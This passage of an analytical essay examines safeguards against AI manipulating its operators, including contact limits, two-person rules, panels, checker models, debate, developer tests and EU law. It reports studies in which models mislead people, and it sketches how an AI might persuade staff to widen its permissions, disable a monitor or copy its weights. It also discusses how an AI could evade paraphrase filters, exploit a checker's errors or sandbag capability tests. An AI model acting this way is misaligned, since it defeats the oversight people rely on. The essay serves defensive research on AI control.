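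The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0. At the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed a little under a fifth of the messages' effect.

Earlier studies seem to conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages with such a label. But these studies asked people what they thought of the messages, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people's views changed. They point out that ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect.

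The experiment was limited to short, one-sided messages on topics about which few people had firm opinions, and its "expert AI model" label sounds more like a recommendation than a caution. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since the experiment took place in the summer of 2024. Older participants did respond less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

Labels don't help operators, who already know that they are dealing with an AI. A warning that this particular AI could be trying to mislead them might help, although it is easier to ignore if it never turns out to be justified. Participants in the quiz by Liu and colleagues had a mild warning, in that they knew their partner might not be helpful, but Claude still often misled them. They became more sceptical after catching it out, which suggests that experience of being misled works better than a general warning,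 as it did with the advertisements.

### Persuasion that looks like ordinary information

Training and warnings work best when manipulation looks different from honest communication. A course can teach operators to be wary of flattery, false urgency and requests for secrecy, which is worthwhile because a weaker AI may well use them. But much of the AI persuasion that researchers have measured consists of ordinary-looking factual claims, and participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely tell which claims were accurate.

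In the same experiments, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. A course in resisting emotional appeals would therefore have left out much of what persuaded people. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels made no difference because logical, factual messages seem credible whoever wrote them.

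An AI could also learn what the training covers, because the research on inoculation is public, and avoid those techniques. An operator might then take the absence of warning signs as evidence of honesty. A superintelligent AI might find techniques that nobody has described, so a course might only teach people to recognise the methods of weaker persuaders.

Teaching operators a routine to follow whether or not they suspect anything avoids some of this. For instance, an operator could learn to check three randomly chosen claims by the AI before approving any request. If 10 of 40 claims are false, she will find at least one false claim about 59% of the time. But she would usually miss a single false claim or a misleading choice of true facts.

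## Limiting contact and dividing authority

Some protections are designed on the assumption that an AI will eventually persuade someone. They limit how much the AI can influence that person and what the person can then do for it. Most of the ideas come from the two proposals discussed under screening. In the whisperer proposal, only a small group of "model whisperers" converses with a newly trained model. The session proposal would test operators before and after each conversation. Neither proposal reports any experiments, so the evidence for each measure must come from other research.

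### Text only, slowly and in short sessions

Under the whisperer proposal, people would at first exchange only text with a new model. Images would come next, then audio, then video, and finally video with sound. A voice can sound frightened or affectionate, and a picture might affect people in ways they don't notice, so each addition gives the AI more ways to influence someone. This sequence would slow testing of any model that will eventually speak or produce images. It would also still allow the best-documented form of AI persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuades experts in text.

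A stricter version would let the model produce only mathematical proofs, code or scientific text. Software can check a formal proof, so an operator has to take little on trust. But a comment in a program can contain any sentence. Scientific text is also full of factual claims, which seem to be much of what persuaded people in the experiments. The operator also couldn't ask the model for an explanation in ordinary language.

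Limits on speed and length have better support, because together they removed AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points, so it kept roughly 70% of the unrestricted AI's effect.

The whisperer proposal suggests less than one message every four minutes but sets no maximum length. If messages averaged 294 words, as the unrestricted AI's did, this limit would allow up to about 74 words a minute, whereas the slowed AI in the experiment wrote at most 36. A laboratory would therefore have to limit message length as well.

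This would make many kinds of work impossible. At one 55-word message every four minutes, an operator would read about 1,650 words in the two hours a day that the session proposal allows. That may be enough to interview a model, but it is far too little to review the code the model writes.

Short sessions should reduce fatigue, and a break gives an operator time to think of objections or ask a colleague. But the conversations in the experiments typically lasted only 14 minutes, so an AI could have a considerable effect within one session and resume after the break.

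### A wait before irreversible decisions

A laboratory could also require a wait between hearing an AI's case for wider permissions and granting them. Neither proposal includes such a wait, but the idea has some support from the finding that most of AI's effect on attitudes disappeared within 5 to 10 months.

That finding doesn't show how long the wait should be. If the effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months by a constant percentage each month, it halved about every three and a half months, and a week's wait would remove only about 4% of it. A week would help more if persuasion fades faster at first, which it may, but the follow-up didn't measure this. The wait would also achieve little if the operator kept discussing the request with the AI.

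Even a short wait also keeps an AI from gaining anything by inventing a deadline, because nobody can approve the request that day. But waiting would also delay the response to real emergencies, so the rule should apply only to steps that give the AI more freedom, and anyone should be able to shut the system down immediately.

### Rewording messages and hiding the operator

Both proposals would have a weaker AI model reword the stronger one's messages before an operator sees them. The session proposal adds a filter to remove emotional appeals and pressure through fear, guilt or urgency. If the stronger model writes, "You're the only one who understands this system. Please approve the change within the hour, or hundreds of people will lose their work," the weaker model might turn this into, "The system requests approval within an hour and predicts data loss otherwise."

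The rewording removes the flattery but keeps the claim about data loss, which may be false. A faithful rewording preserves factual claims and any misleading selection of true ones. If AI is persuasive because of the number of claims it makes, as Hackenburg and colleagues think, rewording would leave most of the effect intact. It should help more against manipulation that depends on exact wording, such as an odd sequence of words that affects people in some unknown way.

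The weaker model would also make mistakes. If it misstates 1% of claims, a report with 40 claims has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one new error. The operator couldn't tell which model made an error unless someone kept the original report. Filtering out urgent language might also soften an honest warning that a test has become dangerous.

A more capable AI might learn to write messages that still have their intended effect after rewording. The whisperer proposal forbids any training on users' reactions to reworded messages, which is meant to prevent this. The ban removes one way for the AI to learn, but the AI might still work out how the weaker model behaves and tailor its messages accordingly.

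A weaker model could also paraphrase what the operator writes before the AI reads it, so that her style and opinions reveal less about her. The AI would keep no long-term memory of her or their conversations. Both measures make it harder for the AI to tailor arguments to her, though tailoring may not make them more persuasive. The lack of memory also makes the AI less useful, because she has to explain the background again each time.

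An AI without memory can still win an operator's trust, because she remembers the 200 correct answers it gave her. It also doesn't need to remember a plan to keep flattering her, since the same model may flatter her every time it is in the same situation. If the AI can search the company's files, it may find her name in code reviews and work messages. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test looked into a project's maintainers without being told to.

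### Two people instead of one

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to agree before anyone takes a sensitive action. Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of giving in when an AI tries to persuade her to widen its permissions. If two such operators must agree to the change and they respond independently, the chance that both give in is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

The two operators probably won't respond independently, because they share an employer, a training course and an AI. If each yields with probability *p* and their outcomes have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both yield is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The correlation would be 0.5 if, for example, the second operator copied the first one's decision half the time, as a busy colleague could easily do, and decided independently the other half.

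The difference matters more over many attempts. If 20 operators each work alone, the chance that at least one gives in is about 88%. If they work as ten pairs, the chance that at least one pair gives in is about 10% when everyone responds independently and 43% when the partners' outcomes correlate at 0.5. (This assumes that the pairs don't influence one another.)

Under the whisperer proposal, two people can't talk to each other directly, and one must approve each of the AI's messages before the other sees it. Under the session proposal, two people work on the same question and record their findings separately, and a serious disagreement triggers a further check. Separate records seem better for independence, since neither person knows the other's answer. But a ban on talking would stop one operator from telling the other that something seems odd. The operators could avoid this problem by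 writing down their own judgements before talking.

The whisperer proposal would also pair people who differ greatly in background, gender and ethnicity, which might lower the correlation. But choosing employees by gender or ethnicity would generally be illegal in the United States, and both are only rough guides to how people think. Pairing someone who knows the code with someone who has doubts about the AI would make more sense, because they would probably notice different problems.

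Two-person rules are common outside AI. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes their use in industries from banking to nuclear weapons. They can fail when criminals coerce both people. In 1983, robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport poured flammable liquid over the two guards who had the keys and combinations to the vault, and the guards gave in. An employee had told the robbers which guards to target. In 2004, criminals held hostage the families of two officials from the Northern Bank in Belfast, and the officials let them into the vault.

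In both robberies, the attackers knew which two people they needed and put the same pressure on each. An AI could similarly show both operators the same misleading evidence. Keeping the operators' names from the AI would help only if it couldn't reach them through a shared report. The robberies are an imperfect guide, though, because threatening someone's family is very different from persuading her, and nobody can count the thefts that two-person rules have prevented.

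Dividing responsibility might even make each person easier to coerce, because someone who holds only part of a code may wonder how much that part matters. Applegate (2014) proposed this hypothesis in *The Other Insiders*, a presentation at Sandia. Applegate planned a survey to compare control by one, two and five people under threats of different severity, but the presentation gives no results.

An operator might likewise approve a doubtful request because she expects her colleague to catch any mistake. This table shows what would happen if that doubled each person's chance of giving in:

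| Who must approve | Chance that each person yields | Chance that the AI gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 10% | 10% |
| Two operators, independent | 10% | 1% |
| Two operators, correlation 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% |
| Two less careful operators, independent | 20% | 4% |
| Two less careful operators, correlation 0.5 | 20% | 12% |

In the last case, the pair is worse than one careful operator. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the second person must check the request properly.

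The effect of a two-person rule also depends on the decision it covers. If two operators must agree to shut an AI down, the AI has to persuade only one of them to object. If it has a 10% chance of persuading each operator, and their responses are independent, it would succeed 19% of the time. A sensible rule would require both operators to agree before the AI gets more freedom and allow either one to stop it.

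### Panels and rotation

The session proposal would have a panel of experts, preferably with different worldviews, discuss every suggestion an AI makes. One member may know something the others don't, and an AI may find it harder to tailor one argument to several people.

A panel that decides by majority vote protects people best against an AI that isn't very persuasive. Suppose a panel has five members who judge independently, and an AI has a 30% chance of misleading each one. It misleads the majority only about 16% of the time. If its argument is good enough to mislead each member 60% of the time, it misleads the majority about 68% of the time, so the panel does worse than a single member would.

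Discussion can improve on a vote if someone has found an error and can show it to the others, but it can also spread one confident member's mistake. A laboratory could reduce this risk by asking members to write down their views before they meet. It could also give at least one member the original logs instead of the AI's summary, because if all five rely on the same summary, they may all miss the same fact.

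Panels take a lot of time, since a one-hour meeting of five people uses five hours of work. If a panel had to discuss every minor suggestion, its members would probably start approving suggestions without much thought.

The session proposal would also replace all operators, reviewers and auditors every two or three months. This should stop them from getting too used to the AI or treating its reports as routine. It would help most against an AI that takes a year to build trust. However, new operators may not know which behaviour is unusual.

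However, rotation exposes more people to the AI. If a laboratory has 20 posts and changes the staff every three months, 80 people will hold those posts in a year. If each person has a 1% chance of giving in, regardless of how long they stay, the chance that at least one gives in rises from 18% with 20 people to 55% with 80. Rotation would reduce that chance only if it cut each person's risk to less than about a quarter of the full-year risk. That is plausible if manipulation depends on the AI getting to know someone over a long time, but not if the AI is looking for one unusually receptive person.

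Rotation also conflicts with the whisperer proposal's ban on moving whisperers to other jobs in the company. A laboratory could combine the two by sending people on paid leave between periods with the AI, but it would need several times as many staff.

### A separate role without access to systems

The whisperer proposal mainly recommends separating conversation with a new model from power over the company's systems. Whisperers would be the first people to talk to the model, after automated tests had given developers some idea of how it behaves. They couldn't write code for the rest of the company, change anyone's permissions or reach the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A whisperer who tried to get such access, evade the limits on contact or bring other people into the conversations would lose the job within 24 hours.

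This directly limits the harm that a persuaded person can do. If an AI convinced a whisperer to copy it to an outside computer, the whisperer wouldn't be able to. The measure helps even if nobody recognises the manipulation and the AI is very persuasive. A laboratory should cut off access much faster than the proposal requires, though, because 24 hours is plenty of time to cause damage.

The separation makes testing less efficient, because a whisperer who finds a fault can't fix it and the engineer who fixes it can't ask the model about it directly. The whisperer's job may also be hard to fill with good engineers, since it offers no access to the company's systems and no route into another post.

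A whisperer's reports are harder to make safe because they are only useful if they influence decisions. An AI could persuade her that a worrying result was harmless, and she could then persuade the engineers. The engineers should therefore treat her report as one piece of evidence and check it against automated tests and the original transcript. Reading the transcript exposes them to the AI's arguments too, but the AI can't respond to their doubts.

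### What the limits assume

The whisperer proposal rests on three assumptions about AI persuasion. One is that neither people nor software can easily detect manipulation. The proposal gives this assumption a 45% chance of being true. If it is false, the limits are stricter than necessary, because a laboratory could let people work normally and step in when it detected manipulation.

The proposal lets other staff talk to a model only after it has passed checks for dangerous persuasive ability. If the assumption is right, these checks may be unreliable, because an AI that can manipulate people undetected might also hide that ability. The checks would have to measure changes in people's beliefs or decisions, as the experiments did, instead of looking for suspicious messages. Even then, an AI that recognised the test could pass by being deliberately unpersuasive.

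The proposal also assumes that a persuaded person can't persuade others in the same way. This is plausible if the AI's power comes from skill in conversation, which a whisperer doesn't acquire by listening. But she can easily pass on a false claim or a misleading selection of facts. If influence spreads from person to person, restricting direct contact only slows it down. Pairs and panels would also be less useful, because one persuaded member could win over the rest.

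This seems the weakest assumption. The proposal allows for an exception when someone feels strongly compelled to share information, but a sincere report containing a mistake would be enough, and someone could write one without feeling compelled to.

Finally, the proposal assumes that persuasion takes time and that no single message is enough. If that is wrong, time limits fail, and using a pair of people helps little, because the person who approves each message has to read it first. Rewording a message might still remove its effect if that depended on the exact words, and the first victim could do less directly without system access. The evidence so far supports the assumption that persuasion takes time and more than one message much better than the one about spreading influence.

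### Whether AI companies could work this way

AI companies in 2026 don't work like the laboratories that both proposals suit, where a few people talk to an AI and everyone else waits for their findings. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, where "led" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

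If Anthropic appointed 20 whisperers in ten pairs, and each pair worked with AI for two hours a day, they would provide 20 hours of paired attention a day, or 2.4 seconds for each of the 30,000 agents. The company would have to shut down nearly all of them or leave most of their work outside the scheme.

Limiting contact would also deprive these companies of much of AI's usefulness. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In those parts, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of this acceleration, and was told that AI helps mainly by assisting people. If so, the gain depends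 on the contact that the proposals would restrict.

Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even with less than a doubling, Anthropic would find an hour's break after every hour of conversation unattractive, especially if its competitors took no breaks.

A temporary version would be easier, in which only whisperers could use a new model for the first few days before the rest of the staff began to use it. Under the proposal, though, others may use the model only if nobody has modified it since its last check. Developers modify a model repeatedly before release, so they would have to repeat the check each time or decide which changes were too small to matter.

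It would also be practical to divide authority over a few important decisions, such as releasing a model, widening its permissions or switching off a monitor. The US National Security Agency introduced a two-person rule for access to sensitive information after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) reports that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators at the time, and that its director blamed the leak on too many people having access. It also warns that no such measure is perfect.

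At Anthropic, software checks every action by the agents on the internal platform. Raj reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans. Ten pairs of reviewers working two hours a day, five days a week, could spend an hour on each of those 50 cases and still have half their time left. They could use some of it to review flagged transcripts chosen at random, in case some manipulation seems unimportant and is ranked too low to reach a human. If 100 of each week's 100,000 flagged transcripts contained such manipulation, a random sample of 50 a week would have about a 5% chance of including at least one in any given week and about a 63% chance over 20 weeks, though the pair reading it would still have to recognise the manipulation.

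## Safeguards in AI systems and in law

Screening people, training them and limiting their contact with an AI are meant to protect them if it is good at manipulation. They would be safer still if the developer knew how manipulative an AI was before anyone talked to it, and had trained it not to manipulate people. Developers can also provide a second AI to check the first, and the law can require some of these precautions.

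### Google DeepMind's threshold and test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in the framework's third version, published that September. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The company describes the level as exploratory and subject to substantial change.

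Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested Gemini 3 Pro against this definition. It recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked with the model, which had a list of manipulative techniques it could use and instructions to persuade them of a position. The others read flashcards with common arguments. The company then compared how far people's views had changed and how willing they were to sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was far below the company's "alert threshold", a lower bar meant to give early warning.

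The research organisation FAR.AI doubts the comparison between the two models. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out that on one measure of belief change, the odds of success more than doubled from the older model to the newer one. The test was too small for even that difference to be statistically significant. For example, if each model talked to 100 people and one changed 10 minds while the other changed 18, the odds would have roughly doubled, but the difference could easily be chance. Kowal and colleagues think Gemini 3 Pro is probably the better persuader. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't mean the model was close to the threshold.

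In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used the same approach with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but wasn't told to use those techniques, and was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with one-sided information.

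An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of the replies from the model without them. But the two were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy. Views changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt than in others, and more in those where the model disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, the results suggest that counting a model's manipulative techniques doesn't show how dangerous it is as a persuader.

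The setting also made a large difference. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and people in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US. Results from volunteers choosing a supplement may therefore be a poor guide to how an engineer decides whether a log entry is harmless. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind wants to study deeply held beliefs next, as well as audio, video and AI agents.

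The framework classes manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses a model to harm others. If a model reached the threshold, the company would have to judge its safeguards against manipulation adequate before releasing it to outsiders. The most important gap for operators is that the company would not have to do this before its own staff used the model or developed it further.

An AI that manipulated an operator for its own ends would fall under the framework's separate part on misalignment, which does cover risky uses inside the company. However, the tests for that part in the Gemini 3 Pro report covered stealth, where the model solved one of four challenges, and awareness of its situation, where it solved three of 11. These tests measure whether a model can avoid suspicion, but not whether it can persuade a colleague. Google DeepMind could close much of this gap by using its existing persuasion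 test for both parts.

### What other developers measure

OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion in its framework for dangerous capabilities. The first version, released as a beta, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the autonomy of models. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), tracks three areas that do not include persuasion.

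OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion outside that framework, through measures including its Model Spec (a document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. It explains less clearly why OpenAI made this change. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules.

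thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion isn't even one of the new "research categories". OpenAI created these for abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking.

The objection seems right, at least for operators. A ban on campaigning may stop a political party from misusing ChatGPT, but it doesn't stop a model from talking an OpenAI engineer into widening its permissions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) could apply to that case because it covers the model's own behaviour, but OpenAI concedes in the document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Even with a written rule, the company needs to measure how persuasive a model would be if it broke the rule.

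xAI, the developer of Grok, does report a manipulation score, but from a much easier test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model plays a game called MakeMeSay against a weaker AI. It has 15 turns to get its opponent to say a secret word without saying the word itself, and it loses if the opponent guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games. xAI describes the game as "particularly simple" and concludes that the model's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk.

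That conclusion is much too strong, because a model can evidently do badly at a word game against another AI and still persuade people. The older Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, yet it was very effective at promoting conspiracy theories in the experiment by Costello and colleagues.

xAI also tests for sycophancy, which matters for slower kinds of influence. In simulated conversations, Grok 4.20 endorsed users' delusions 2% of the time, down from 8% for Grok 4.1. In another test, two users with opposite opinions asked the same question, and the model gave them substantially different answers in 35% of cases, about as often as Grok 4 did. Training may have made Grok better at contradicting delusions without making it less inclined to tell people what they want to hear. An operator with a wrong but perfectly sane theory about a failed test would get little benefit from the improvement.

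Anthropic's experiment with analysts is closer to an operator's work than any of these tests. But each company measures something different, so nobody can tell from their results whose model is the most manipulative.

### Models that refuse to persuade

Developers can also train a model to refuse requests to persuade people of something harmful. FAR.AI measures this by instructing a model to argue for a statement and counting how often it tries. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to support for terrorism. The test doesn't measure whether the arguments work, because it would be unethical to try the most harmful ones on people.

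FAR.AI's first results, published in August 2025, covered 12 models from five companies. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily tried to persuade someone else to commit one. On topics that nearly everyone would consider harmful, even the model that did this least tried to persuade about a quarter of the time.

By February 2026, the gap between companies had widened. Kowal and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful statements, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done so 35% of the time.

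Gemini's compliance rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the task as research and the other urging the model to try as hard as it could. The rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the model reasoned more before each answer. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero regardless of how much they reasoned. These results show that a company can train a capable model to refuse such requests reliably, and that a newer model may be worse than the one it replaces.

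More importantly for human control of AI, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, up from roughly 0%. Developers may have good reasons to allow some of these arguments, since people legitimately debate how much authority AI should have and researchers need examples of bad arguments. But a model that readily argues against human control when asked has had practice at making that case, which an operator might not want.

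A model's refusals mainly protect people from others who would use it to manipulate them. Refusals show how a model responds to an open request for manipulation, but a misaligned AI would act without one. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, the agent pressured a software maintainer without being asked to manipulate anyone, though the developer's misuse filters were switched off.

### Assistants that check another AI

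A second AI could read the first one's messages and warn the operator about manipulation. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to find manipulative techniques is a simple version of this. In their results, the replies with the most obvious tricks weren't reliably the most persuasive, so detecting tricks is a limited way to identify persuasive messages. Like the filter for emotional language in the session proposal, the second AI could also mishandle honest warnings and let calmly worded falsehoods through.

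Checking facts is probably a better use for an assistant. In the earlier example, an operator would have needed over three hours to check 40 claims, one of which was false. If an assistant catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, it will flag about three claims, which she can check in 15 minutes. It has a 10% chance of missing the false one. These figures are invented, but even a mediocre assistant could save her a lot of time.

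An assistant could also help against selective truth, which ordinary fact-checking can't detect. In the earlier example of 100 logged incidents, an AI showed the operator only 20 reassuring ones. An assistant could read all 100 and tell her that most of the other 80 were worrying, but only if it had its own access to the logs.

The assistant has to be capable enough to notice the deception and trustworthy enough to report it, but a model that meets one requirement is less likely to meet the other. A company may have good reason to trust an older, weaker model, but that model is more likely to miss a subtle falsehood. A copy of the AI under suspicion would be capable enough, but it could have the same hidden goals. Another company's model might be a reasonable compromise, though it could share some of the same blind spots, and a company may not want to send confidential work to an outside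 model.

A capable AI could also look for the assistant's weak points. Suppose the assistant misses 10% of false claims on average, and the AI can predict which ones. If 20 different false claims would serve the AI's purpose, and the assistant's errors are independent, the chance that the assistant would miss at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An assistant's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects someone from an AI that can predict its errors.

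The operator may also come to trust the assistant more than the AI it checks. If the assistant is wrong or compromised, she could be worse off than if she had stayed suspicious of both.

### Debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question and a person, or a weaker AI, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judge. The method depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute. If one AI told an operator about nine safety tests that had gone well but left out a tenth that had gone badly, its opponent would have an incentive to point out the omission.

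*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) summarises mixed results from earlier debate experiments. Short debates did not clearly help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In later experiments where only the debaters could see the text, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI. Another team found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because it means persuasive skill can help judges reach the truth when both sides have it.

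In these experiments, the questions had known answers and someone had to defend a wrong one. Carro and colleagues tested whether the debaters' own beliefs also matter. They put 300 moral and other contentious questions to four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They treated a model's stable answer as its belief and kept the 145 questions on which every model stayed consistent after rewording. The models then debated one another in three rounds of about 200 words each, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

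All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This was also true when a model tried to convince the judge without an opponent. Carro and colleagues say this supports the view that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The support is weak. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show that debate leads a judge to the truth. The judge was also an AI, and in debates it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it, so its own opinions evidently mattered a lot. If the debaters' beliefs often matched the judge's, the debaters would win more often when arguing for those beliefs, even if sincerity had no effect. A human judge with different opinions might not favour the sincere side.

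Insincere arguments may be hard to spot. When GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for and against what that model believed, without knowing which were which, it rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant. An operator who took these qualities as signs of honesty could easily trust the insincere argument.

Debate also works badly if one side is much better at it. In debates where each model argued both sides of every question, o3 won more than 70% of the time, so its success didn't come from having the easier side. A trustworthy but weaker debater could lose to a stronger one even when it was right. The judge also tended to favour whoever spoke second. Having both sides submit their arguments at once can fix that, but a gap in ability is harder to fix.

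Carro and colleagues also described the judge to the models before they chose which side to defend. The models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed likely to hold. For a real debate, it would be sensible to assign the sides and tell the debaters nothing about the operator. The laboratory would also need some assurance that the two AIs weren't cooperating, because two debaters with the same hidden goal could agree to leave out the tenth test.

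### What European law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only if these practices "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. A chatbot could break this law by frightening sick people into abandoning their treatment, but almost certainly not by flattering someone into donating 20 pence.

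A law needs some limit like this, or it would ban much ordinary advertising. But the limit leaves out the harm to a person's autonomy that El-Sayed and colleagues consider wrong in itself. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. A regulator might struggle to show that larger harm if each conversation looked trivial.

The Act is less useful for protecting operators. It generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. The ban would probably not cover a new model that manipulated its first testers, even though they have the power to release it. The ban could apply once the company used the finished system in its own business in the EU. Even then, a regulator would have to show that an operator's decision to skip a safety check had caused, or was likely to cause,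 significant harm.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses manipulation more directly. It gives developers of the most capable models a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following the code's safety chapter must always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The code's description of manipulation includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it could cover an AI that manipulated a minister or a chief executive. An AI that persuaded a junior engineer to disable its monitor would fit better under loss of control.

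Under the code, companies are also expected to assess these risks during development and not only at release, so it should cover some of what happens inside a laboratory. But it leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they measure manipulation. An experiment with 10,000 people shows what a model can do to human beings, which a word game between two AIs does not.

Legal penalties act on companies rather than AI systems, and they usually come after the harm. A fine gives a company a reason to be careful next time, but it would be little help if a manipulated operator had already copied a dangerous model to an outside machine. To protect operators, a rule would have to require companies to test on volunteers how persuasive a new model is before their own staff began working with it. Those volunteers would be the first people exposed to the model, so they would need to have no access to the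 company's systems and no say over the model's release.

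## Whether protection can keep pace with more capable AI

Testing a new model on volunteers shows how persuasive that model is, but a laboratory also has to prepare for models that don't exist yet. To do that, it needs some idea of how fast persuasive power grows and why.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get their basic pay, but they stayed for nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their change in attitude with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

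Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made models slightly more persuasive, by 1.59 percentage points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). This pattern was clear among models that the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way, but it disappeared among commercial models, whose developers had each used their own methods of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

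Post-training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimate that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI's methods are secret, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive or whether the company intended it.

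Developers can also train models specifically to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train a "reward model" that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. A superintelligent AI might do the same with far more drafts. This method added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. A small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations had no clear effect.

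The instructions given to the models also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction.

Personal information, such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their view, added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). This seems to be the experiment that *Personalized to Persuade* lists as one in which personalisation did not work, although it did have a small effect.

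The most persuasive models tended to be the least accurate. Overall, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to supply facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

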